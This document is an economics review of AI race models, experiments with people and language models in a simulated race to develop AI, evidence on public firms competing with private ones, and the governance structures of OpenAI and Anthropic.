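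A lab that slows down gives the others a better chance of winning. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be more careful. But if their chance of winning is below one half, a further gain in speed also raises it by more than before, which gives them a reason to speed up. In Gan's main case, with three labs and a prize of three times the stake, these two effects cancel, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. A larger slowdown leads the others to slow down too, but by less, and it achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

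Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. The result doesn't apply to a safety lab that published alone, which would give rivals its findings without receiving theirs. Even industry-wide publication would leave out private research and reach foreign competitors.

Rivals may also slow down because each can see the other's restraint and respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and widening the gap further never lowers the hazard. If the hazard is low, both firms race; at intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria; and at high levels, only pacing is.

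Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they kept pace with safety research. Pacing is better for both if racing carries an average risk of catastrophe of more than about 10% a year, but each may still race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses. Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its latest models, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

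Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and that the danger ends only when both firms have stopped. One firm's restraint can then affect how far its rival goes. The figures in one example imply a 78% chance of disaster if two profit-seeking firms race until each would stop if the other did. If one firm never develops the technology, the other stops sooner, and the chance falls to 44%. A safety lab in place of one of the firms could therefore remove a little under half of the risk by abstaining. The rest would remain because its rival would profit from developing the technology to that point even without competition.

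Restraint works less well if the rival learns of it late. If each firm would take long enough to learn that the other had stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They always race forever if each thinks the other is very unlikely ever to stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. A record of keeping safety promises might help a lab by giving rivals a reason to believe it will stop when it says it will.

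The decision to release a finished system can work differently. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each choose whether to release an AI system now or test it first. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. If the two systems are similar and testing is unreliable, a firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's release. Too few firms may then release early, even if the only goal is to maximize their joint profit. If a firm would learn more from testing than from its rival's release, the rival's release makes it more eager to release too, and both may release too soon. All of this assumes that the harm from an unsafe release is limited enough for anyone to learn from it.

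### A safer lab's reason to hurry

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to deploy AGI, even an enormous potential catastrophe deters nobody. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss that each of two players would suffer in a catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys gets

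qV − (1 − q)D − I,

and the other gets −(1 − q)D. The catastrophe costs both players the same, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. A player deploys if V is more than I/q.

For example, suppose I is 10, D is 100 and q is 0.8. A player deploys once AGI is worth more than 12.5, although it expects a loss below 37.5. If we count both players' losses, deployment isn't worthwhile below 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, because a worse catastrophe raises the break-even value but not the value at which players deploy.

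This looks inconsistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that greater danger favors restraint. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's result differs because it assumes that if one player waits, the rival will deploy at once, with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival would wait too, both could use the time to make the system safer, and D would affect the decision again. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the usual defense of racing as the claim that if we don't build it, they will. Tan's model assumes this claim and works out what follows, so it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

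Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first. If the loser gets a quarter of the value, the threshold in the example doubles from 12.5 to 25, and if the players split the value equally, neither gains by going first. A safety lab could make part of this change alone by promising a quarter of its winnings to its rival, which would raise the rival's threshold to 16.7 if the rival believed the promise.

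In the model, a lab that thinks itself safer than its rival is more willing to deploy. Suppose it puts its own chance of a safe system at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.75. It then believes that deploying first would reduce the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth 5 when D is 100. The value of AGI above which it deploys drops from 12.5 to 6.25. With a gap of ten points, it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap", since the players that fear a catastrophe most may be the quickest to deploy.

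If the lab is right that its rival is less safe and about to deploy, going first lowers the risk. But a lower threshold for deployment can lead the lab to deploy earlier, when safety research is less advanced. Each player may also believe that it is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

The safety lab in the speed example also keeps racing only to stop a careless rival from winning. Yet it goes at less than half its rival's speed, because going faster makes it more dangerous too. If the risk from its winning were lower than its rival's and did not depend on speed, it would choose the highest speed available. A lab's belief that it can hurry without becoming less careful therefore affects its behavior as much as its concern about catastrophe does.

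## Experiments on racing and restraint

The race models differ on whether other labs slow down when one lab does. Experiments can test how people respond to a cautious competitor, at least in simple games. Two studies from 2026 used the same AI race game, one with people and one with language models. A few market experiments have also included a seller with a public objective.

### People in an AI race

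In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both companies choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns 1.4 points more than Safe development in that round, whatever the other company does. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average.

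The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The table shows a company's expected points in a nine-round race for three patterns of play, followed by how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

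| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival that is always Safe | Participants' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 10%, two companies that always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two that always choose Safe, so they have little reason to hold back. At the higher risk levels, both would do much better if they both stayed Safe. But a company that never chooses Unsafe can't win outright, and a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move.

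Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare only the 60% and 90% versions, and they found no difference between them. They added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted, and participants chose Unsafe more often in that version. Each person's attitude to risk, measured before the race with a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked at how choices depended on the course of the race, and they had not predicted the findings below.

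The clearest finding is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. An Unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, after controlling for the participant's own last move and the gap between the companies. Since participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, this corresponds to an Unsafe rate of roughly 67% after an opponent's Unsafe move and 46% after a Safe one.

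If the opponent's move caused the whole difference, a company that always chose Safe would reduce its rival's Unsafe moves by about a fifth. But the rival would still make about four Unsafe moves in nine rounds, and one would be enough to win, so the cautious company would almost always lose the race.

The true effect may be smaller. Each participant's moves also influence the opponent's, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are not causal. They fitted another model that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. In that model, when a participant has just played Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the equivalent version of the main analysis. The smaller effect could be due to chance (p = 0.06). A computer opponent that chose its moves at random would give a cleaner test.

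The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both companies have just played Safe, each step a participant is behind raises the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. If the participant has just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step behind appears to lower the odds by about a sixth. When the analysis pools these cases, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

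The payment rules also give trailing participants a reason to take risks. Because only a winner can suffer a setback, a participant who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points each round without danger. A real lab that has fallen behind might likewise feel it has little to lose, but its haste could still harm everyone else.

The experiment leaves out that kind of harm, because an Unsafe move endangers only the company that makes it. Every participant played for personal earnings, and the stakes were small (an extra 1.4 points is worth about 3 pence). The results are therefore evidence about whether people imitate a cautious competitor when money is at stake. They can't show whether a company would slow down to avoid a catastrophe that would also hurt others, or how rivals would treat a competitor they knew wanted to prevent one.

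### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-company game, each against a copy of itself. The table compares the models' play with the human participants'.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
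| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that predicts each player's next move from five facts: the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The percentage is the share of the total weight that the model gives to the rival's last move. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its next one. Players who choose Unsafe about equally often can therefore respond very differently to a competitor.

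These weights are easy to overinterpret because they don't measure how strongly a player responds, and even for people the five facts predict the next move only slightly better than chance. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading for another reason. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the opponent's last move mostly indicates which version of the game they were playing.

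Having each model play against a copy of itself seriously limits what the experiments show about restraint. Two copies tend to be cautious or reckless together, so few races match a consistently cautious company with a reckless one. Pairing different models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, would show more about whether one company's caution spreads.

The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe every time at a maximum risk of 10% and 54% of the time at 90%, a much larger drop than among people. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level. Individual people varied far more than repeated runs of one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three. Nearly all of the two Claude models' play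 fell into two patterns that begin with both companies choosing Safe.

Pham and colleagues extended the race to three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. But each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding a company also changes the payoffs and lengthens the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

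In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. The pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take risks. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because a company that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

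Instructions had a much larger effect than anything a rival did. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, though, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. The same method could test whether giving one company a safety objective makes the others more careful. Pham and colleagues wrote an instruction for an executive who believes that rival firms do best through mutual restraint, but they report no results for it.

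It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Changing the story around the game changed its choices when the letter P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. The seven models may well have done better, but we can't tell from their play alone whether they were reasoning about a rival or reacting to the wording.

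### Laboratory markets with a public firm

Economists have given some players a public objective in laboratory markets, but these experiments are about prices, capacities and managers' contracts rather than safety. Higashida (2018), in *Subsidies to Public Firms and Competition Modes under a Mixed Duopoly*, found little experimental evidence on mixed oligopoly.

The experiment in *Exclusionary Pricing by State-Owned Enterprises* (Heine and Sluijs, 2026) comes closest to the standard theory. A smaller entrant faces a dominant seller that is either a private firm, an inefficient state-owned firm, or a state-owned firm that pursues social welfare. Sellers often set prices low enough to drive their competitor out, in both private and mixed markets. The welfare objective supported more aggressive pricing, which led the entrant to leave. When the state-owned firm was inefficient, the private entrant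 stayed in the market and eventually displaced it.

This is crowding out in its strongest form. In the simplest models it does no harm, because a public firm left alone in the market keeps selling at cost. But Heine and Sluijs found that after a competitor left, the remaining seller charged a monopoly price and total surplus fell. Driving out a rival can therefore do harm if the survivor doesn't keep its price low. We can learn less about restraint from the experiment, because its welfare-maximizing seller competes harder instead of holding back.

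Higashida's experiment shows that rivals' reactions depend on whether the public firm sells more or builds more capacity. Pairs of Japanese undergraduates first chose how much capacity to build and then set prices. One student in each pair ran a private firm and earned its profit. The other ran the public firm and earned 0.7 times its profit plus 1 for each unit sold, so this player had a reason to expand but no direct stake in total surplus. After ten rounds, Higashida raised the public player's reward for sales in some sessions and added a reward for capacity in others.

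| Private firm's average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Public firm earns more for sales** | | |
| Capacity | 68.1 | 71.3 |
| Price | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| **Public firm earns more for capacity** | | |
| Capacity | 70.6 | 61.7 |
| Price | 36.0 | 36.2 |

The private firm lowered its price and total surplus rose when the public firm had more reason to sell. When the public firm instead had more reason to build, the private firm built less and hardly changed its price. These results fit the theory that a public firm disciplines a private rival through prices and crowds it out through quantities. But the main comparison uses only 18 pairs in the first case and 15 in the second, and Higashida counts rounds played by the same pair as separate observations in the significance tests. No group kept the same rewards throughout, so some of the change may come from practice, although practice alone wouldn't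 explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

Higashida also looked at how players responded to each other from round to round, which bears more directly on restraint. Before the rewards changed, players in the capacity sessions built about 0.2 units more for each extra unit their partner had built in the previous round, and less when their partner had built less. Higashida calls this conditional cooperation. But players in the sales sessions, who had the same rules at that point, responded by only 0.05 units, which could be due to chance. In the capacity sessions, the response was no longer clear after the rewards changed. So a single cautious player would have had at best a weak and temporary influence on their partner.

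Laboratory experiments have also examined whether owners can influence a competitor by changing their own manager's objective. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) studied two private firms whose owners could pay managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. Theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did. Avoiding the bonus was the better choice because managers did not respond as the theory predicts when the two firms had different contracts.

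In *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, Du, Heywood and Ye (2013) repeated the exercise with one profit-maximizing owner and one welfare-maximizing owner. Both gave sales the weight that theory predicts only when a computer played the manager or after they had practiced with a computer manager. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* gives a theoretical reason why predicting the other side matters. If each firm reasons only a limited number of steps ahead, welfare is highest when the public firm reasons exactly one step further than its rival.

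## Field evidence: what private firms do when a public rival enters

Sellers in laboratory markets are volunteers playing for small sums. Economists have also measured how private firms responded when governments set up pharmacies, milk stores and schools alongside them.

| Market | What the government did | How private firms responded | Model that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, Mexico | Opened stores selling subsidized milk | Lower prices, no exit | Price competition with a fixed number of firms |
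| Medicines, Chile | Opened cheap public pharmacies | Higher prices | Entry that draws off price-sensitive customers |
| Schools, New York | Gave public schools more money | Exit | Free entry |
| Schools, Dominican Republic | Built public schools | Exit, with lower fees and higher quality among survivors | Free entry for the exits, price and quality competition for the rest |
| Schools, Pakistan | Gave public schools grants | Higher quality | Quality competition where the private firm follows |
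| Schools, Peru | Improved public schools | Fewer pupils, lower quality | Quality competition where the private firm retreats |

Most of these studies compare changes over time in places that got a public rival sooner with changes in places that got one later or never. Comparing places with and without a public rival at a single point in time would be misleading, because governments choose where to enter. If mayors open pharmacies where medicines are already expensive, the pharmacies will seem to have caused the high prices.

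### Cheap milk and cheap medicines

Liconsa, a company owned by the Mexican government, sells fortified milk through its own stores at about a third of the average price of private brands. Buyers have to register and often queue early in the morning, and blind tasters rated the milk below private brands. *Should the Government Sell You Goods?* (Jiménez-Hernández and Seira, 2022) tracked what households bought as more than 1,500 new stores opened. A year after an opening, households were 10 percentage points more likely to buy government milk and 3 points less likely to buy private milk. The price of private milk fell by about 2.4%. No private suppliers seem to have left, and the prices of other goods, such as soft drinks, did not show the same pattern.

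The public rival disciplines private firms through prices, as models of price competition between differentiated products predict. The effect is small considering that the rival charges a third as much, but it reaches everyone who buys private milk.

Jiménez-Hernández and Seira also estimated a model of the market to compare the stores with other ways of spending the same money. If the government closed the stores and gave households cash, private prices would rise again and consumer surplus would fall by 12% of the program's cost. Vouchers for private milk would cause a larger loss of 20%, because sellers would raise their prices and capture about a quarter of the subsidy. Poorer households gain from the stores, while richer ones would be better off with cash. These comparisons are less certain than the measured fall in prices, because they depend on the model's assumptions about how households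 choose milk.

In Chile, by contrast, public competition raised private prices slightly. Local governments opened public pharmacies in 146 of the country's 344 counties between 2015 and 2018. These pharmacies also charged about a third of private prices, partly because they could buy through a public agency that bargains with drug makers. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) found that 18 months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies' sales were about 4% lower and their prices were 1% higher.

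Their explanation draws on a model by Chen and Riordan (2008), in which a new competitor has two effects on an existing firm's price. Losing customers gives the firm a reason to charge less. But if the customers who leave are the most price-sensitive, those who stay will accept a higher price.

For example, suppose a private pharmacy pays 2 for a drug and has 100 customers, of whom 45 would pay up to 10 and 55 would pay up to 6. It earns 400 by charging 6 and 360 by charging 10, so it charges 6. Then a public pharmacy takes 20 of the customers who would pay only 6. The private pharmacy would now earn 320 by charging 6 but still 360 by charging 10, so it raises its price to 10. If the public pharmacy had instead taken 20 customers from both groups in proportion, the private pharmacy would have earned 288 by charging 10 and 320 by charging 6, so it would have kept its price at 6.

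Chile's public pharmacies were well suited to dividing the market this way. They stocked an average of 2.2 versions of a drug, compared with 15.2 at private pharmacies, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home than the public one. People who switched saved a lot, while everyone else paid slightly more. Atal and colleagues estimate that a public pharmacy in every county would reduce spending on medicines by 1.6%, or 61.5 million dollars a year, which is 8.6% more than the pharmacies would cost. Ignoring the rise in private prices would overstate the savings by 64%. The researchers found no effect on avoidable hospital stays.

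The counties that opened pharmacies were larger and richer than the others, so the study relies mainly on when each pharmacy opened. Sales and prices showed no unusual trend beforehand, which supports the comparison. But both effects were still growing after 18 months, so the long-run result could differ.

The public sellers in Mexico and Chile both offered a lower-quality product at about a third of the private price, but private prices rose in one country and fell in the other. The response of private rivals therefore depends on which customers they lose as well as on the public firm's price. A safety-motivated lab that draws away the most safety-conscious customers could likewise leave its rivals with less reason to add safeguards.

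### When private schools close

In the 2007–08 school year, New York City adopted a new funding formula for its public schools. About half received more money, an average of $450 per student, and the rest saw no change. Dinerstein and Smith studied the effect on private schools in *Quantifying the Supply Response of Private Schools to Public Policies* (2021). According to the American Economic Association's *How public policy affects private schools* (2021), they found that an extra $1,000 per student at a public elementary or middle school reduced the number of private schools nearby by 6%. Small private schools and those that offered much the same as public schools were the most vulnerable.

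Private school closures can make a small shift in demand much larger. Suppose a private school needs 20 students to cover its costs and has exactly 20. If five leave for a better-funded public school, the private school closes, and the other 15 must move even though they preferred to stay. Dinerstein and Smith estimate that such changes in the supply of private schools account for 20% of the reform's effect on enrollment. The figure was 32% in a 2016 draft of their paper, so it seems sensitive to how they model families' choices. The formula also did not distribute money at random, and neighborhoods whose schools gained the most may have been changing in other ways.

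The Dominican Republic set out to increase its number of public classrooms by 78% in four years. To prevent corruption, it used lotteries to decide which contractor would build each school. Established firms tended to finish sooner than individual builders, so chance partly determined when each neighborhood got its school. *The Equilibrium Effects of Public Provision in Education Markets* (Dinerstein, Morales and colleagues, 2022, preliminary draft) uses this variation in timing to estimate how the new schools affected private schools within a kilometer.

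The average neighborhood had three private schools. Three years after a public school opened, a neighborhood had 0.78 fewer private schools than it otherwise would have had, and the surviving ones had cut their fees by about a third. When cheap private schools close, families who care a lot about price have to find another school, and the survivors lower their fees to attract them. Many of these families were looking for another private school, whereas in Chile the price-sensitive customers left the private market altogether.

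The closures fit the free-entry models, but the lower fees don't, because surviving firms in those models behave as they did before. New York may be closer to that prediction, since the 2016 draft detected no change in the surviving schools' test scores or revenue. But the study had little data on these schools, so it may have missed a change.

Dinerstein, Morales and colleagues found no overall effect on students' test scores, although students in the affected neighborhoods received about 27% more hours of teaching. The new public schools were somewhat worse than the average private school, which offset improvements elsewhere. *The Competitive Effects of Improved Public Provision* (Neilson, Dinerstein and Otero, 2019), an earlier summary of the project, reported higher scores, so the result may change again.

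Their simulations also suggest that the effect depends on how many public schools the government builds. If the new schools are only as good as those actually built, a small expansion lowers average learning, because students move to weaker schools while few private schools respond. An expansion somewhat larger than the actual one raises learning, and the best expansion is nearly three times the actual size. If the new schools are better, the best expansion is smaller, because building too many drives out good private schools as well as bad ones.

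### Whether private quality rises or falls

The strongest evidence that a better public competitor can improve private quality comes from a randomized trial in Pakistan. *Crowding in Private Quality* (Andrabi, Bau and colleagues, 2024) studied grants to public schools in randomly selected villages that had several public and private schools. Four years later, public school test scores were 0.2 standard deviations higher than in the other villages, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Scores at private schools, which received no grants, had risen by as much. The gain was larger at private schools whose market power was more threatened. Counting the private schools' gains made the program 85% more cost-effective.

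In the Dominican Republic, test scores at the surviving private schools also rose, by about 0.07 standard deviations. This estimate is less reliable than the one for closures because it does not use the lotteries and may reflect other differences between neighborhoods. The improvement also appeared almost as soon as the public school opened, which is surprising if test scores depend on several years of teaching.

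Peru had the opposite experience. Its public education budget grew by 75% between 2011 and 2016, and public schools improved so much that they overtook most private ones in test results. *Public Gains, Private Strains* (Fagernäs, de la Fuente Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compares urban private schools with and without a public school within a kilometer. Enrollment at those with a public school nearby fell by 10% after four years and 17% after seven, relative to the others. Their test scores also fell, and a separate analysis of individual pupils over time suggests that the loss of their best students did not cause the drop.

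Models of quality competition allow for both responses. In Peru, private schools may have switched to a cheaper, lower-quality product once public schools overtook them, or they may have lost too many pupils to justify the fixed cost of quality. Data on fees might help show which happened, but Fagernäs and colleagues had none for the period. They also could not separate the effects of Peru's many reforms in those years.

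A safety-motivated lab would hope that its rivals respond as private firms did in Pakistan. The difference between the two countries suggests that rivals are more likely to match the lab's improvements if they can keep most of their customers while doing so.

### Which public firms enter, and where

None of these public sellers behaves quite like the welfare maximizer in the models. Chile's first public pharmacy made the mayor who opened it more popular, and dozens of other mayors followed, many of them shortly before the 2016 local elections. When Atal and colleagues told randomly selected residents about their public pharmacy, support for the mayor rose by about 6 percentage points, although the estimate is only marginally significant. Liconsa aims to supply cheap, nutritious milk. The Dominican government's planning documents did not consider how new schools would affect private ones,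 whereas a welfare maximizer would have taken its rivals' responses into account.

These sellers also received public money. The Mexican government pays 40% to 50% of the cost of producing and distributing Liconsa's milk, and the average Chilean county loses about $164,000 a year on its pharmacy. A safety-motivated lab usually has to cover its costs from sales or investors, so it can't undercut its rivals for as long.

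Governments also tend to enter markets that are already working badly. Three chains had about 80% of Chile's pharmacy market, and the authorities had found them guilty of fixing prices. Many Dominican public schools were so overcrowded that they taught in shifts. A public firm has more to correct in such places than it would in a competitive market. Comparing early openings with late ones doesn't solve this problem, because both are in places that governments chose.

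In all six cases, the public rival competed by offering lower prices, extra places or better teaching. A lab that slows down for safety offers customers less, at least at first, and none of these studies shows how private firms respond to that.

### Does public research displace private research?

Research is closer to what AI labs do, but studies of public research rarely cover a public competitor. In the United States in 1996, governments paid for about a third of all research and development (R&D) but carried out only 9% of it in their own facilities. Most public research money went to companies, universities and other outside organizations.

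David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of statistical studies, most of them about government contracts with companies. The careful studies tend to find that private research spending rises with public spending, but David and colleagues call the overall evidence ambivalent. One problem is that a promising field attracts both kinds of money, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other.

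Spending figures can also hide displacement of private research. Suppose companies employ 100 researchers at 100,000 dollars each, and a new public program hires so many people that salaries rise by 10%. If the companies cut back to 95 researchers, they do 5% less research but spend 4.5% more on it. Someone who looked only at spending would conclude that the public program encouraged private research. The same could happen in AI if a public project competed with private labs for researchers and chips.

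Governments may fund research in promising fields, where firms would have spent more anyway. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) addresses this problem by using changes in military research budgets, which depend more on politics and foreign threats than on an industry's commercial prospects. With data on industries in many rich countries and on French firms, it finds that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. This is good evidence that paying firms to do research can lead them to spend more of their own money, but weaker evidence of how they respond to a public lab that competes with them.

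David and colleagues warn that an average can hide clear cases of public R&D displacing private R&D, and think it more useful to find out when this happens. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, goes too far in *Debunking the Myth That Federal R&D Investment “Crowds Out” Private R&D* (2020) by treating the question as settled in favor of public research.

*Public R&D, private R&D and growth* (Huang, Lai and Peretto, 2025) offers a theory of why the studies disagree. In the model, public research hurts private firms because the taxes that fund it reduce what households spend on the firms' products. It also helps them because public researchers make company researchers more productive and add to the knowledge that firms use.

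If the government cuts public research, households have more to spend, so existing firms sell more and have a reason to do more research. But their researchers become less productive without public knowledge and help, so each firm's research may rise or fall at first. The higher sales then attract new firms, which take away the existing firms' extra sales. Their researchers are still less productive, so each firm ends up doing less research than before the cut.

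The pattern is different for all firms combined, where more public research raises total private research when the public share is small and lowers it when the share is large. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right if one covers single firms and the other whole countries, or if one covers the first few years and the other several decades.

Huang and colleagues fit a fuller version of the model to the United States. When they halve public research's share of employment, to mimic its decline between 1964 and 2021, long-run growth in income per person falls from 2% to 1.44% a year. They report that Ziesemer (2024), in *Evidence on an endogenous growth model with public R&D*, tested an early version of the model on data from rich countries and found results closely in line with it. The estimate still depends on how useful public research is to private firms, and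 a public AI project that kept its methods secret for safety reasons would give them little of that benefit.

Most of this literature assumes that displacing private research is bad. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, question this, because firms racing for the same prize may already be doing too much research, such as information technology companies that develop competing designs, each hoping its own will become the standard. But they find little evidence that overinvestment is common, perhaps because competitors learn so much from each other's work. Where there is too much research, they would rather make the prize smaller, for instance by weakening intellectual property rights, than have a public lab displace private research. To displace it, a government would need to know which fields had too much research and be able to do the work as well as a private firm.

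### The race to sequence the human genome

The sequencing of the human genome is the closest historical case of a research race between a public and a private lab. The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded mainly by the American government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that aimed to sequence the genome by 2001. The public project moved its deadline up to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished its sequence in April 2003.

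The public lab sped up when a private competitor appeared, as it does in the model of a race that continues until one lab wins. It also had the motive that Bontems and Vercammen describe, because a private winner could have charged for the result. We can't tell how much of the acceleration came from the rivalry, since faster sequencing machines reached both sides in the same years. The case also differs from a race for a single prize, because the public project released new data within a day and Celera used those data in its own draft.

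Celera sold access to its sequence and restricted what buyers could do with it. Its control over a gene lasted only until the public project sequenced the same gene, about two years at most. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared later work on these genes with work on genes that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and the effect lasted after the restrictions ended. Celera's genes were not a random sample, and researchers may have found them less interesting to begin with, so Williams also followed the same genes as they became public, and still found an effect.

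Rushing was valuable for the public project because it made the sequence freely available sooner, and finishing early did no obvious harm. A safety-motivated AI lab could not assume that rushing would be harmless.

A public lab can also protect access to discoveries without trying to win the whole race. David and Hall describe how the US National Institutes of Health experimented with patenting gene sequences in the 1990s, after a private company began filing patents on gene fragments. Such a strategy is meant to stop private firms from gaining exclusive rights to discoveries that would be more useful if anyone could license them freely.

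## The record of AI labs with a safety mission

Most leading AI developers say they want AI to be safe. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes such statements from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic went further and wrote such a goal into their legal structure. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both now compete for customers and researchers with developers that have no such structure, so their record is the closest thing to evidence from a real mixed oligopoly in AI.

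### What binds the labs

A firm's objective can influence its rivals only if they can see it, the firm can't easily change it, and they believe the firm will act on it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Rivals can read this purpose, but it binds the company only loosely. Under Delaware law, by default a majority of the voting shares can abolish it. Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting it, so people hurt by a catastrophe can't sue over this unless they also own shares. Suing became easier for shareholders when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, because an investor in a listed company needs only $2 million of stock rather than 2% of all shares.

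Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that five trustees with no financial stake in it would elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust is probably harder to undo than public benefit status, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Outsiders can see who sits on the board, but not whether the trustees have ever caused it to put safety before profit.

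More unusually, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A profit maximizer would have no reason to promise this, whereas the safety lab in the race models doesn't mind losing to a careful rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and nobody else can enforce the promise. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years, and OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026. Keeping the promise might also achieve little while other labs were racing. In Polborn's model, a lab that drops out lowers the risk if one rival remains, but not if two do.

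OpenAI has changed its structure as it has needed more money. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company to raise capital and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. In October 2025 it turned this company into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and dismiss directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the change go ahead after OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

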